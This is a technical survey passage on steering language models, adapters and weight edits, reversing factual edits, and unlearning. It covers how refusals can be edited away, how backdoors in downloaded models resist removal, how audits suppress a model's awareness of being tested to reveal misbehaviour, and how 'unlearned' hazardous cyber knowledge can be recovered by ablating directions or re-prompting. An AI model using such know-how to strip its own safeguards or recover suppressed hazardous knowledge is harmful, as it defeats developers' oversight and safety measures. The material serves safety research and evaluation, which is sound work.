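Steering hardly changed reasoning, with entanglement below 2 percent in every case. It changed social behaviours and moral and political judgement most, with entanglement above 10 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and around 5 percent in the other two models. The largest single loss in social behaviour was 76 percent. This is a problem for developers, because many would first check a steered model with a test of general ability, which covers the abilities that steering disturbs least.

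Some side effects were hard to predict from the behavior being steered. Steering against false statements made Gemma-2-2B lean further left politically and Llama-3.1-8B further right. The researchers also tried conditional steering, which steers the model only on inputs that meet some test and should therefore have fewer side effects. When they used it to stop Llama-3.1-8B from contradicting the text in its prompt, the model became more biased and more likely to answer harmful requests.

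The severity of the side effects depended on the goal. When Siu and colleagues reduced bias by ablating a direction made from average differences, the intended change was 5 to 7 times as large as the entanglement. When they used the same method on false statements, the intended change was always less than half the entanglement, and in Gemma-2-2B the target behaviour got worse. Success with a steering vector on one problem in one model is therefore weak evidence that steering will work as well on another problem or model.

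Ostermann and colleagues describe steering as highly specific, meaning that it changes the chosen behaviour and little else, but they warn that overlapping representations can spread its effects. Steering at a single layer also changes the activations that every later layer receives, and the effects on behaviour can be broad. They can include emergent misalignment, which *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* reports from a vector trained on a single example.

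A developer also cannot check for such effects by asking the model about itself. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, applied the same steering to four open-weight models as they answered questionnaires about risk and as they performed risk-taking tasks. The directions that controlled the models' answers were largely separate from those that controlled their behavior, so a steered model could describe itself as cautious and still take the same gambles as before.

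### Prompting and fine-tuning as alternatives

A developer who wants a briefer model could also ask for short answers in the prompt, which often works better than steering. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning on 500 concepts in Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion weights. The models had to include a given concept in their answers while still following the user's instruction and writing fluently. Prompting did best overall, followed by fine-tuning. The best trained steering method was competitive with some forms of fine-tuning, but steering with average differences or sparse autoencoders did far worse.

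AxBench is an odd test for safety work because, as Goyal and Daumé note, it rewards a model for mentioning the concept even where it makes no sense, and it doesn't clearly measure whether other behaviours stay intact. It therefore ranks methods by how well they produce an effect, not by how few side effects they have.

Later work has narrowed the gap. Hewitt points to several studies in which trained vectors steer better than vectors computed from average differences and reduce text quality less. One of them, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), also found that its steering had an advantage over prompting for suppressing a concept, because it withstood jailbreak prompts that defeated a written instruction. Users can try to override an instruction with their own prompts, but they have no direct way to remove a vector. Steering has also matched fine-tuning on some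 narrower tasks. Ostermann and colleagues cite work by Panickssery and colleagues in which steering changed a model's tendency to flatter about as much as fine-tuning did, while general knowledge stayed intact.

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) compared steering a model while it runs with steering it during training. The researchers made vectors for traits such as evil, flattery and inventing facts, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on data that encouraged those traits. Subtracting a trait's vector while the fine-tuned model was running reduced the trait, but stronger steering also lowered MMLU scores. Adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards also limited the trait, and preserved more of the model's general ability.

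Adding an unwanted trait through a steering vector during training can help keep the model from learning it, as the two-score model from the fine-tuning example shows. That model refused 88 percent of the time, and one training step on a bad example cut this to 56 percent. Now suppose a steering vector adds 4 to the score for compliance during the step. The model already predicts the bad answer with 88 percent probability, so the loss is low and the gradient shrinks from 0.88 to 0.12. The weights therefore change much less, and the model still refuses 85 percent of the time after the developer removes the vector.

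Steering during training is harder to reverse than steering while the model is in use, because the vector is removed after training and its effects remain in the fine-tuned weights. *Persona Vectors* found that steering during training had fewer side effects.

### An attempt to switch off backdoors

If steering can suppress an unwanted trait, it might also suppress a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. This would help people who download models that strangers have modified. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose names indicate that someone has removed their refusals. A user can't easily tell whether the uploader also added a backdoor.

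In November 2026, Harabor and colleagues reported trying to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. They built one of their steering directions from the six questions in an earlier Anthropic post, which had used probes to detect backdoored behaviour. That direction worked no better than random ones. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them.

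A likely reason is that a direction can reveal a behaviour without controlling it. Cao and colleagues had similarly found that their probe could still identify harmful requests in models that no longer refused them. A direction made from the trigger itself worked better for Harabor and colleagues, but a user who knew the trigger could avoid it, and finding it is hard. In *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 benchmark of detection methods, some techniques could flag a tampered model but none reliably uncovered the backdoor.

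*Ghost Hunt* also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to written answers. A model may still pick the right letter when it can no longer write a coherent paragraph. This casts some doubt on the usual way of choosing a steering strength, including the limits Korznikov and colleagues took from MMLU. A developer would do better to read samples of the model's writing as well.

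### Audits and products

The large laboratories' publications describe steering mainly as a tool for research and audits. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with that model, describes how auditors suppressed internal representations linked to recognizing a test, to see whether the model behaved well only because it knew it was being tested. Some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. OpenAI's researchers steered GPT-4o along the "toxic persona" direction to test whether that direction caused emergent misalignment. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, reported that the output vectors of single neurons steer open-weight models about as well as trained methods. The same neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

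Korznikov and colleagues took their features from Goodfire, an interpretability company, and one of their case studies concerns a production model that users could steer through a public interface. A large laboratory could also steer a product without announcing it, so we can't tell from published work how common steering is in products.

Steering a model during an audit avoids some of the risks of steering a product, because no customer acts on the steered answers and the auditor can discard the session afterwards. Side effects can still mislead the auditor. If a model misbehaves after steering suppresses its awareness of being tested, the cause may be the lost awareness or the general weakening of refusals that even random vectors produce. An auditor can check by repeating the test with random vectors of the same length. *Ghost Hunt* used this comparison to show that the probe direction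 had failed.

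## Adapters and weight edits that can be taken out again

A steering vector works only while a program keeps adding it to the model's activations. Developers often want a change that stays with the model file. They can store an adapter next to the weights, or make a small edit to the weights and keep a record of it, and they may be able to remove either change later.

### How an adapter attaches and detaches

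LoRA training starts with random numbers in the matrix $A$ and zeros in $B$. Their product is therefore zero, and the model begins exactly as it was. For an input $x$, the layer computes

$$h=W_0x+\frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

Here $r$ is the rank (the number of columns in $B$), and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the adapter's strength. To detach the adapter, the program leaves out the second term.

An adapter can be tiny compared with the model. The *LoRA* paper reports that one adapter for GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, takes up 35 megabytes, while the model takes up 350 gigabytes. Storing one copy of the model with a hundred adapters therefore takes about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. A server can also keep the base model in memory and swap adapters as the task changes.

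Detaching an adapter removes only what the model learned through it. Anything the base model learned earlier stays in its weights, unless the developer used the original training to put the unwanted knowledge in a module built to be deleted.

### Merging, subtracting and rounding

Subtracting a merged adapter gives back $W_0$ only in exact arithmetic. Computers store each weight with limited precision, so they round the sum of $W_0$ and $BA$. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps only two to three significant decimal digits.

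Suppose a number format keeps three significant digits and an adapter adds 0.004 to every weight. A weight of 1.23 becomes 1.234, which rounds to 1.23, so merging has no effect on it. Subtracting 0.004 gives 1.226, which also rounds to 1.23, the original value. But a weight of 0.998 is not restored. Adding 0.004 gives 1.002, which rounds to 1.00, and subtracting 0.004 then gives 0.996. The merge lost the last digit because storable numbers are ten times farther apart just above 1 than just below it.

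Errors like this arise only when a weight crosses a point where the gap between representable numbers changes. Removing a small adapter should therefore restore most weights exactly and leave a few slightly off.

Rounding can do much more damage to the adapter itself. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) measured this in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, using an adapter for Nemotron-3.5, NVIDIA's 120-billion-weight model. The median change to a weight was 1.5 percent of one BF16 rounding step, and merging the adapter changed only 2.6 percent of the targeted weights. The update lost about two thirds of its overall size. In NVIDIA's compressed release of the same model, which stores these layers in 8 or 4 bits, the loss was 93 percent, and the 4-bit layers did not change at all.

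Rounding keeps a change if it is large compared with the local rounding step, whether or not it matters to the model's behaviour, so the part of the update that survives points in a different direction from the full update. In BF16, the surviving change had a cosine similarity of about 0.26 with the trained one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

*Scale-QLoRA* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which merging an adapter into 4-bit weights rounds them to the nearest storable values. If the adapter is small enough, those are the base model's values, and the adapter's changes are lost. In two tests, the merged models had accuracies of 75.6 and 74.4 percent, compared with 74.0 and 73.9 percent for the base models. Smaller differences between merged and unmerged models are common. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026)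 compared merged and unmerged versions of 51 checkpoints in BF16. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a merged version only if it gave the same answer as the unmerged one on at least 99 percent of 3,406 test prompts and its three main scores barely changed. Three of the 51 met these conditions.

This matters if the adapter carries a safety fix. A developer who tests the model with the adapter attached and then merges the adapter may release a model that has lost much of the fix. Sandha and colleagues avoid the problem by rounding the merged weights at every training step, so they release the same weights they train. Their BF16 model scored 69.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical computer tasks, compared with 60.7 for the original.

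### The Recoverability Factor

Konduru proposes a score for how completely a rollback restores a model's behaviour. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written $D$, which measures how far apart two models' output probabilities are on a fixed set of prompts. The divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical. With $f_0$ as the original model, $f_{\text{adapt}}$ as the adapted one and $f_{\text{rec}}$ as the model after rollback, the Recoverability Factor is

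$$RF=1-\frac{D(f_0\,\|\,f_{\text{rec}})}{D(f_0\,\|\,f_{\text{adapt}})}$$

If adaptation causes a divergence of 2 and the rollback reduces it to 0.5, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means full recovery, and 0 means no recovery.

Konduru tested versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 3 billion weights. Fully unloading a detachable module left a divergence below one millionth, which gives a score of 1. Direct changes to the weights scored 0 at every strength. The weakest change left a divergence of 0.17 in the smaller model and 0.36 in the larger, and the strongest left about 15 in both.

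The zero follows from the rules of the comparison, so it is not strong evidence for adapters. Konduru did not keep a snapshot of the original weights, so the model after "rollback" was as far from the original as the model before it. The two divergences in the formula were therefore equal, which makes the score zero. With a snapshot, the score would have been 1, because restoring the exact weights restores the exact behaviour, as Konduru states in a proposition on reversibility.

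The detachable module's base weights stayed frozen throughout, so they served as a snapshot of the original model. The experiment therefore compared a developer who kept the original weights with one who didn't. The paper's numbers also conflict. Another table lists the recoverability of direct weight changes as 30 percent in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 40 percent in the 3-billion-parameter model. It also lists 10 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model that is missing from the description of the experiments.

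Adapters still have a practical advantage, because many can share one saved copy of the base model and a developer can remove one without losing the others. Suppose a developer makes ten changes and later finds that the third is faulty. If each change was a round of fine-tuning, returning to the checkpoint before the third also discards the seven that followed. The developer can keep the other nine if each change was an adapter trained separately on the same base. Removing the third works less cleanly if later adapters were trained with it attached, since they may depend on it.

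### Writing steering into the weights

A developer can also write a steering operation into the weights, so that it applies to every input without any extra program. Suppose $d$ is a direction of length 1 that stands for some trait, found by comparing examples with and without it. Reducing the trait means subtracting a fraction $a$ of whatever the layer outputs along $d$. Since the layer's output is $Wx$, the developer can make the subtraction once, in the matrix:

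$$W'=W-a\,dd^{\top}W$$

For a neutral example, let the first activation of the earlier two-by-two layer measure how formal the model's writing is, so $d=(1,0)$. The formula then shrinks the top row of the matrix and leaves the bottom row alone. With $a=0.5$, the edit halves the row:

$$W_0=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\longrightarrow\quad W'=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Anyone who knows $d$ and $a$ can undo this by doubling the top row. For any direction, and any $a$ below 1, the inverse is

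$$W=W'+\frac{a}{1-a}\,dd^{\top}W'$$

With $a=1$, the edit removes formality completely:

$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

No multiplication can turn the zeros back into 1 and 2, and the inverse formula would divide by zero. A matrix with a top row of (5, −3) would have produced the same result, so the original row can't be recovered from the edited weights. To keep the edit reversible, the developer has to store the removed row. The removed part and the direction together take little space, no more than a LoRA adapter of rank 1.

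Rounding makes the distinction between these cases less sharp, because inverting the edit multiplies any rounding error along $d$ by $1/(1-a)$, which is 2 when $a$ is 0.5 but 100 when it is 0.99. An edit that strengthens a trait is easier to reverse. It adds $a\,dd^{\top}W$, which multiplies the top row by $1+a$ in the example, and the developer can later divide that row by the same number.

These edits scale something the layer already produces. Ordinary steering adds the same vector for every input. No change to $W$ can reproduce that, so the vector has to be added to the bias.

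### Edits that stay while behaviour returns

These calculations assume that nobody trains the model between making the edit and removing it. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when somebody does. They made two edited versions of each of five chat models with 3 to 14 billion weights. One edit suppressed refusals, with $a=1$ in the three Llama models and strengths that varied by layer in the other two. The other strengthened a direction for brevity.

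They then gave the edited models two kinds of ordinary training. The first was supervised fine-tuning on about 262,000 examples from a general instruction dataset, of which roughly 0.1 percent contained refusals. The second was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a separate reward model tended to give harmful answers lower scores. The averages across the five models were as follows.

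| Stage | Harmful requests refused | Length of brief answers, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 107.8 |
| After the edit | 6% | 60.7 |
| After the edit and supervised fine-tuning | 61% | 68.6 |
| After the edit and reinforcement learning | 7% | 59.4 |

The models kept an average of 31 percent of the refusal edit's effect after supervised fine-tuning and 98 percent after reinforcement learning. They kept 73 percent of the brevity edit's effect after supervised fine-tuning and 103 percent after reinforcement learning, which means their answers became slightly shorter still. Glass and colleagues warn against using these results to compare the training methods, because the two used different data and settings. They think the edits faded most where the training data encouraged the opposite behavior. The instruction data contained some refusals but little that encouraged long answers.

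The results behind the averages varied widely between models. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B kept 56 percent of the refusal edit's effect, but SOLAR-10.7B refused as often as it had originally. The brevity edit survived fully in all three Llama models and disappeared from SOLAR.

The obvious explanation would be that training had reversed the edits. To check, the researchers measured how strongly the weights wrote along the edited direction before the edit, after it, and after the later training:

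$$\rho=\frac{\lVert d^{\top}W_{\text{trained}}\rVert-\lVert d^{\top}W_{\text{edited}}\rVert}{\lVert d^{\top}W_{\text{original}}\rVert-\lVert d^{\top}W_{\text{edited}}\rVert}$$

A value of 100 percent would mean training had restored the original strength. The average was 0.4 percent. It was only 1 percent even for the refusal edit after supervised fine-tuning, where most of the behaviour came back. A second measure, which compared the whole training update with the reverse of the edit, never exceeded 0.79 percent.

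So the models had started refusing again through some other mechanism, while the edit stayed almost intact. Glass and colleagues do not know what that mechanism is, and they measured only the matrices that contained the edit. One possibility, consistent with Cao and colleagues' probe results, is that the models still recognised harmful requests and needed only a few examples to relearn to refuse them.

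Removing an edit after later training therefore need not bring back the earlier model. In the formality example, suppose that training after the half-strength edit adds 0.1 to the top-left weight and 0.2 to the bottom-right one. Doubling the top row now gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6&1\\0&1.2\end{pmatrix}\quad\longrightarrow\quad\begin{pmatrix}1.2&2\\0&1.2\end{pmatrix}$$

The later training remains, but the inversion has doubled the part of it in the top row. By Glass and colleagues' measure, training had restored only about 4 percent of this edit, so a check of the edited direction would suggest that the edit was still safe to invert.

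Effects on behaviour could be larger. In SOLAR, supervised fine-tuning returned answers to their original length with the brevity edit still in place, so removing the edit might make them longer than they were originally. Similarly, a model that has relearned refusal might refuse too much once its old refusal direction is restored. Glass and colleagues did not test this. They recommend checking an edited model's behaviour again after any further training, and prefer steering at run time where possible because the developer can then compute a new vector for the new weights.

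### Reversing edits to single facts

Some edits change one fact, such as updating a model that still names Olaf Scholz as chancellor of Germany so that it names Friedrich Merz. ROME, a widely used editing method, does this by adding a rank-one matrix, the product of one column and one row, to a single weight matrix in the middle of the model. MEMIT and AlphaEdit spread their edits over several layers and can change many facts at once. A developer who keeps the added matrix can subtract it later, as with a merged adapter. But people can also use these methods to plant false information in a model that others download, and those users don't have the added matrix and often don't have the original weights either.

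Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, trained part of a model to produce the answer that an edit had inserted, using only the edited weight matrix. For ROME edits, this method found the inserted answer 91 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the model. It reached at least 87 percent on types of fact that were missing from the training examples.

One way to reverse an edit uses singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size. An edit has to be strong to override the model's original answer, so it tends to dominate the largest pieces. Deleting up to 15 of these restored the original model's next word for 94 percent of ROME edits in GPT2-XL, 80 percent in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63 percent in Qwen2.5. The method removed the planted answer more often than it restored the original one. In Llama 3, the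 planted answer remained in about 6 percent of cases, so roughly one edit in seven ended with neither answer.

Other editing methods leave fainter traces. The researchers reversed 75 percent of MEMIT's edits in Mistral-7B and 55 percent in Qwen2.5. AlphaEdit places its changes where they interfere least with other knowledge, and tracing succeeded for fewer than 3 percent of its edits. The researchers could still reverse 64 percent of AlphaEdit's edits in Llama 3, but only by deleting more than 2,000 pieces from each edited matrix.

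The old answers come back because the edits mostly hide them. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a single mask for each model and editing method. Each mask sets the same 5 to 15 percent of the edited layer's weights to zero for every edit. This made the original answer more likely than the new one again for 68 to 82 percent of edits not used to train the mask. Their analysis suggests that an edit sends an unusually strong signal to later layers, which drowns out the old fact. When they blocked the same positions while making an edit, editing success dropped from 98 to 38 percent.

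A user may want to remove one harmful edit from a model but keep the useful ones. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*. They edited 100 facts in each model, then tried to reverse 50 of the edits by shrinking only selected entries within the largest pieces. In one test on Llama 3, the model's next word matched the original model's for 76 percent of the reversed ROME edits, up from 28 percent before reversal. Of the ROME edits they wanted to keep, 84 percent still gave the edited model's next word. With MEMIT, the figures were 59 percent for the reversed edits and 55 percent for the edits they wanted to keep. Editing the 50 facts back did as well on the reversed facts in this test and kept more of the other edits, 91 percent with ROME and 77 percent with MEMIT.

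Factual edits can also disappear when nobody is trying to remove them. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that models can lose edited facts during further training, even when the researchers had filtered anything related to those facts out of the data. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that full fine-tuning damages many more edits than LoRA does, and that AlphaEdit's edits fade faster than MEMIT's. A developer who corrects a fact and then continues training therefore needs to test the correction again, as with embedded steering.

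These reversals all change the weights, so they need access to them. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, recovered old answers by changing only the prompt. They edited three models of up to 8 billion weights with five methods, then trained 16 vectors that go before each question. The same vectors brought back the original model's top answer for 80 percent of edited facts that were not used in training. Some of this may come from generally better recall, because similar vectors also helped unedited models answer factual questions.

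A version made of ordinary text recovered 49 percent. Finding that text requires access to the weights and a set of facts with known original answers, but anyone can then paste it into a prompt. If a developer uses an edit to hide someone's personal data, a user with only chat access may be able to recover the data.

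## How unlearning methods suppress knowledge

Unlearning is meant to make all of the old material unrecoverable, which editing a fact often fails to do. Whether a method succeeds depends partly on what counts as removal.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

The strictest standard for unlearning is to match a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. Training is partly random, for example in the order of the examples, so the same data can produce many slightly different models. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines unlearning as exact when the method produces each possible set of weights with the same probability as retraining would. Matching a retrained model's answers on a list of test prompts does not meet this definition.

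Exact unlearning produces the model that training without the deleted data would have produced. This is easy for a very simple model, such as one that is just the average of its training data. If the data are 2, 4 and 9, the model is 5. Multiplying 5 by 3, subtracting 9 and dividing by 2 removes the 9 and gives 3, the average of 2 and 4. A language model has no such shortcut, so exact unlearning means repeating the training without the deleted data, which takes far too much computation to do for every request.

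Approximate unlearning adjusts the trained model to bring it close to the retrained one. For some methods, the difference between the two has a mathematical bound under certain assumptions. The three language-model methods described below have no such bound, so developers have to rely on tests.

Removing data is also a different task from removing a capability. A newspaper that wants its articles out of a model can supply the articles, and retraining without them satisfies the request even if the model can still describe the same events from other papers' coverage. A developer who wants a model to be useless for hacking has no complete list of the data to remove. As Xu and colleagues point out, a fact or capability may come from records that nobody has identified. Leaving out one hacking manual does little if a thousand forum posts teach the same thing. A deployed system can also keep information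 outside the model's weights, in search indexes, caches or an assistant's memory of past conversations, and unlearning doesn't remove it from there.

Most methods that retrain the weights try to minimise a sum of this form:

$$J(\theta)=\lambda_f L_f(\theta)+\lambda_r L_r(\theta)+\gamma\,\Omega(\theta,\theta_0)$$

The forget loss $L_f$ is low when the model does badly on the forget set, and the retain loss $L_r$ is low when it does well on the retain set. The optional last term grows as the weights $\theta$ move away from the original weights $\theta_0$. The constants $\lambda_f$, $\lambda_r$ and $\gamma$ set how much each term counts. No term compares the model with a retrained model, because the developer doesn't have one. The methods differ mainly in $L_f$.

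### The WMDP test

Researchers often test the removal of dangerous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a 2024 benchmark. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) explains that the benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four answers each and comes with biology and cybersecurity texts to forget and to retain. WMDP's makers wanted a public test because existing ones were private and covered only a few specific routes to misuse, according to the abstract on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

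A developer trains the model to forget a set of texts and then tests it with four-option multiple-choice questions. Guessing would score 25 percent, so a score near that looks like success. But the questions measure dangerous abilities only indirectly, and a model might fail questions about malware and still be able to write it. The model also has to answer with a letter, so anything that stops it from matching an answer it knows to the right letter lowers the score too.

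### Lowering the probability of a text

Gradient ascent is ordinary training run backwards. Its forget loss is the usual training loss with the sign changed:

$$L_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here $y$ is the text to forget, $x$ is what comes before it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set. The loss falls as the model assigns the text a lower probability.

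The two-score model from the fine-tuning example shows how this can escalate. The scores now stand for a right answer and a wrong one. At scores of (2, 0), the right answer has a probability of 88 percent, and one step at a learning rate of 1 lowers it only to 85 percent. But the size of a step is proportional to one minus that probability, so the steps grow as the right answer becomes less likely. Once the model almost never gives the right answer, each step moves the scores more than eight times as far as the first one did. The loss has no minimum, so training has no natural stopping point.

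Negative preference optimization, or NPO, adds a brake. It adapts a method that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers, and uses only the worse ones, which here are the texts to forget. Let $r$ be the probability the model now gives a text, divided by the probability the original model gave it. The loss is

$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

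This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, which equals 1 at the start. With $\beta=1$, the multiplier drops to 0.18 once the text is ten times less likely than it was at the start, and to 0.02 once it is a hundred times less likely. With a smaller $\beta$, the multiplier falls more slowly as the text becomes less likely.

Both losses depend only on the probability the model assigns to the text, and training can lower that probability without erasing the fact. Suppose the score for the right answer is $wm+b$, where $m$ is how strongly an early layer recalls the fact, $w$ is how strongly a later layer passes it on, and $b$ is a bias term. With $w=1$, $m=2$ and $b=0$, the score is 2. A gradient step changes each number in proportion to its effect on the score, which is 2 for $w$ and 1 for each of the others. Subtracting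 half of those amounts gives $w=0$, $m=1.5$ and $b=-0.5$, so the early layer still recalls the fact but the later layer no longer passes it on. The score falls to −0.5, and against a wrong answer with a score of 0, the probability of the right one drops from 88 to 38 percent.

The early layer still retrieves the fact at three quarters of its former strength. If someone sets $w$ back to 1, the score rises to 1 and the probability to 73 percent. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) claims more generally that methods relying solely on backpropagation, the standard way to compute such gradients, "only deactivate unwanted capabilities, not remove them". The toy example supports a milder claim, since the step did weaken the memory a little.

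### Scrambling the activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, targets the activations in the middle of the model instead of its answers. The developer picks a random direction $u$ of length 1 and a size $c$, and keeps both fixed. If $h_\theta(x)$ is a layer's activations on a text and $h_0(x)$ is what the original model computed there, the full loss, with forget set $F$ and retain set $R$, is

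$$L_{\text{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\lVert h_\theta(x)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_0(x)\rVert^2$$

The first term is low when hazardous text produces activations close to $c\,u$, and the second is low when harmless text produces the same activations as before.

Activations that equal $c\,u$ exactly would carry no information about the question, but the model can greatly lower the loss by adding a large push along $u$ whenever the topic is hazardous. For example, if the activations are (3, 4), with $u=(1,0)$ and $c=10$, adding 10 to the first number gives (13, 4). This cuts the first term of the loss from 65 to 25 and leaves the second number unchanged. Later layers usually rescale their input to a standard length, so the second number becomes 0.29 instead of 0.8, and a fact that depends on it is harder to read. Directional ablation along $u$ gives (0, 4),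 so the second number becomes 1 after rescaling and the fact is easier to read again.

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* reports that ablating a direction in an RMU model's activations recovered much of its hazardous knowledge, though not all. It describes RMU as flooding the activations with junk on hazardous topics. An RMU model is therefore a bit like a model with a steering vector trained into its weights that switches on for certain subjects.

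Some researchers steer the model instead of retraining it. They find sparse autoencoder features that respond to hazardous material and set each one to a negative value whenever it activates. *Don't Forget It!* reports that its version of this method keeps more harmless knowledge than RMU does. Like any steering, this leaves the hazardous knowledge in the weights.

### Inside 23 unlearned models

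The losses allow a model to hide knowledge, but that doesn't prove trained models do so. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained with various methods to forget the WMDP-cyber texts. They concluded that most of the methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". The detailed figures here come from 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study.

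On the usual test of WMDP-cyber's 1,987 questions, in which the model picks A, B, C or D, some of the 23 unlearned models scored close to 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. Fourteen of the 23 still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Implausible-sounding wrong answers may have helped a little, but a model that had lost the knowledge should be right only about a quarter of the time if all four answers sound equally likely.

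The researchers looked at individual neurons to find out how unlearning suppressed the answers. Each neuron adds one fixed vector to the model's activations, multiplied by how active the neuron is, so it works like a small steering vector whose strength depends on the input. One of the tested models has about 460,000 neurons.

In some unlearned models, text about the targeted subject, such as cybersecurity, triggers a disturbance that scrambles the model's later computation, much as a secret phrase triggers a backdoor. The methods that looked successful on the multiple-choice test worked this way. RMU's loss encourages the same solution, since it is low when activations are abnormal on one subject and normal everywhere else.

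The disturbance can be simple to remove. On cybersecurity questions, unlearning shifted the models' activations in a common direction. With two methods, K-FADE and CUT, the right answer ranked first on only 32 to 47 percent of questions. Removing that one direction from the activations raised this to between 72 and 84 percent. So a model that does poorly even without the letters may still have most of the answers, and we can't assume that the nine models outside the group of fourteen had lost theirs.

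In other models, the right answer seems to emerge partway through the layers, and the last layers then suppress it. 新智元 lists four methods that work this way: gradient ascent, NPO, a variant called SimNPO, and TAR, which its designers meant to resist tampering. The suppression relies on neurons that were already active on every kind of text. Unlearning made these neurons 3 to 50 times more active, and hundreds of times more active in TAR's case.

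A neuron that is always on can work as a blocker because its effect is nearly constant. If it normally lowers the right answer's score by 0.1, making it 30 times more active lowers the score by 3. A right answer that led by 2 then trails by 0.9. Losses that depend only on the output would be expected to produce this kind of change, since a change close to the output is enough to reduce them.

In several models, the researchers restored only a few dozen neurons, about one in ten thousand, to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. This helps locate the change. A few dozen neurons are unlikely to store the answers to hundreds of questions, so they probably act as a shared switch. The method would be pointless as an attack because it requires the original model, which an attacker could simply use instead.

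Experiments on ordinary facts support this reading. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched off neurons in an untouched model until it got a known fact wrong. According to 新智元, 15 of the 18 facts they tested took between 44 and 273 neurons each. If making a model lose one fact takes about as many neurons as restoring a whole set of hacking answers, the unlearning method probably didn't suppress the facts one at a time.

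Other researchers had already suspected that a single mechanism suppresses many unlearned facts. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) proposes that unlearning installs an inhibitor that acts only in certain contexts. This would explain why retraining on some of the removed facts also brings back others, since it disables the inhibitor they share. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons" and try to prevent them from forming, so that less of the knowledge resurfaces in later training.

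### Lost focus on key words

A user who can only type prompts cannot restore neurons or remove directions, but may be able to recover suppressed knowledge without doing so. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) studied unlearned models through prompts alone. They tested six methods on three models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Four of the methods combined gradient ascent or NPO with a retain term, one was RMU, and one subtracted a weight update learned from the forget set, much as Rezaei and colleagues did. The material to forget was BBC news, the Harry Potter books or the biology texts from WMDP.

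They measured how much each token in a question contributed to the model's answer by deleting the token and checking how much less likely the answer became:

$$C(x_i,y)=LP(x,y)-LP(x\setminus x_i,\,y)$$

$LP$ is the average log probability of the answer's tokens. If it is −0.5 with the full question and −2 without the word "Scotland", that word contributes 1.5. The tokens with the largest contributions are the key tokens. For each question, the researchers checked whether the key tokens were similar before and after unlearning.

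One test question was what pay rise health workers in Scotland's National Health Service had accepted. The original model correctly answered 6.5 percent. After unlearning, it no longer relied on words such as "rise" and "Scotland", and answered 7 percent. The researchers then tried to recover lost answers by adding a short instruction to focus on some of the original key words. For comparison, they also sampled several answers to the unchanged question. The results below are averaged over the methods.

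| Material | Kept its focus, answer still right | Kept its focus, answer lost | Lost answers recovered by sampling | Lost answers recovered by stressing key words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 70% | 35% | 34% | 51% |
| Books | 50% | 28% | 15% | 31% |
| WMDP biology | 24% | 18% | 31% | 54% |

The first two columns are weaker evidence than they look. A model that gives a different answer will rely on different words, so the lost focus may result from forgetting rather than cause it. The recovery experiment is more convincing, because the researchers changed the focus and the answers came back. But they tried several combinations of key words per question, and on a four-option test some attempts will succeed by luck. The key words also came from the original model, so someone without that model would have to guess them, though they all appear in the question.

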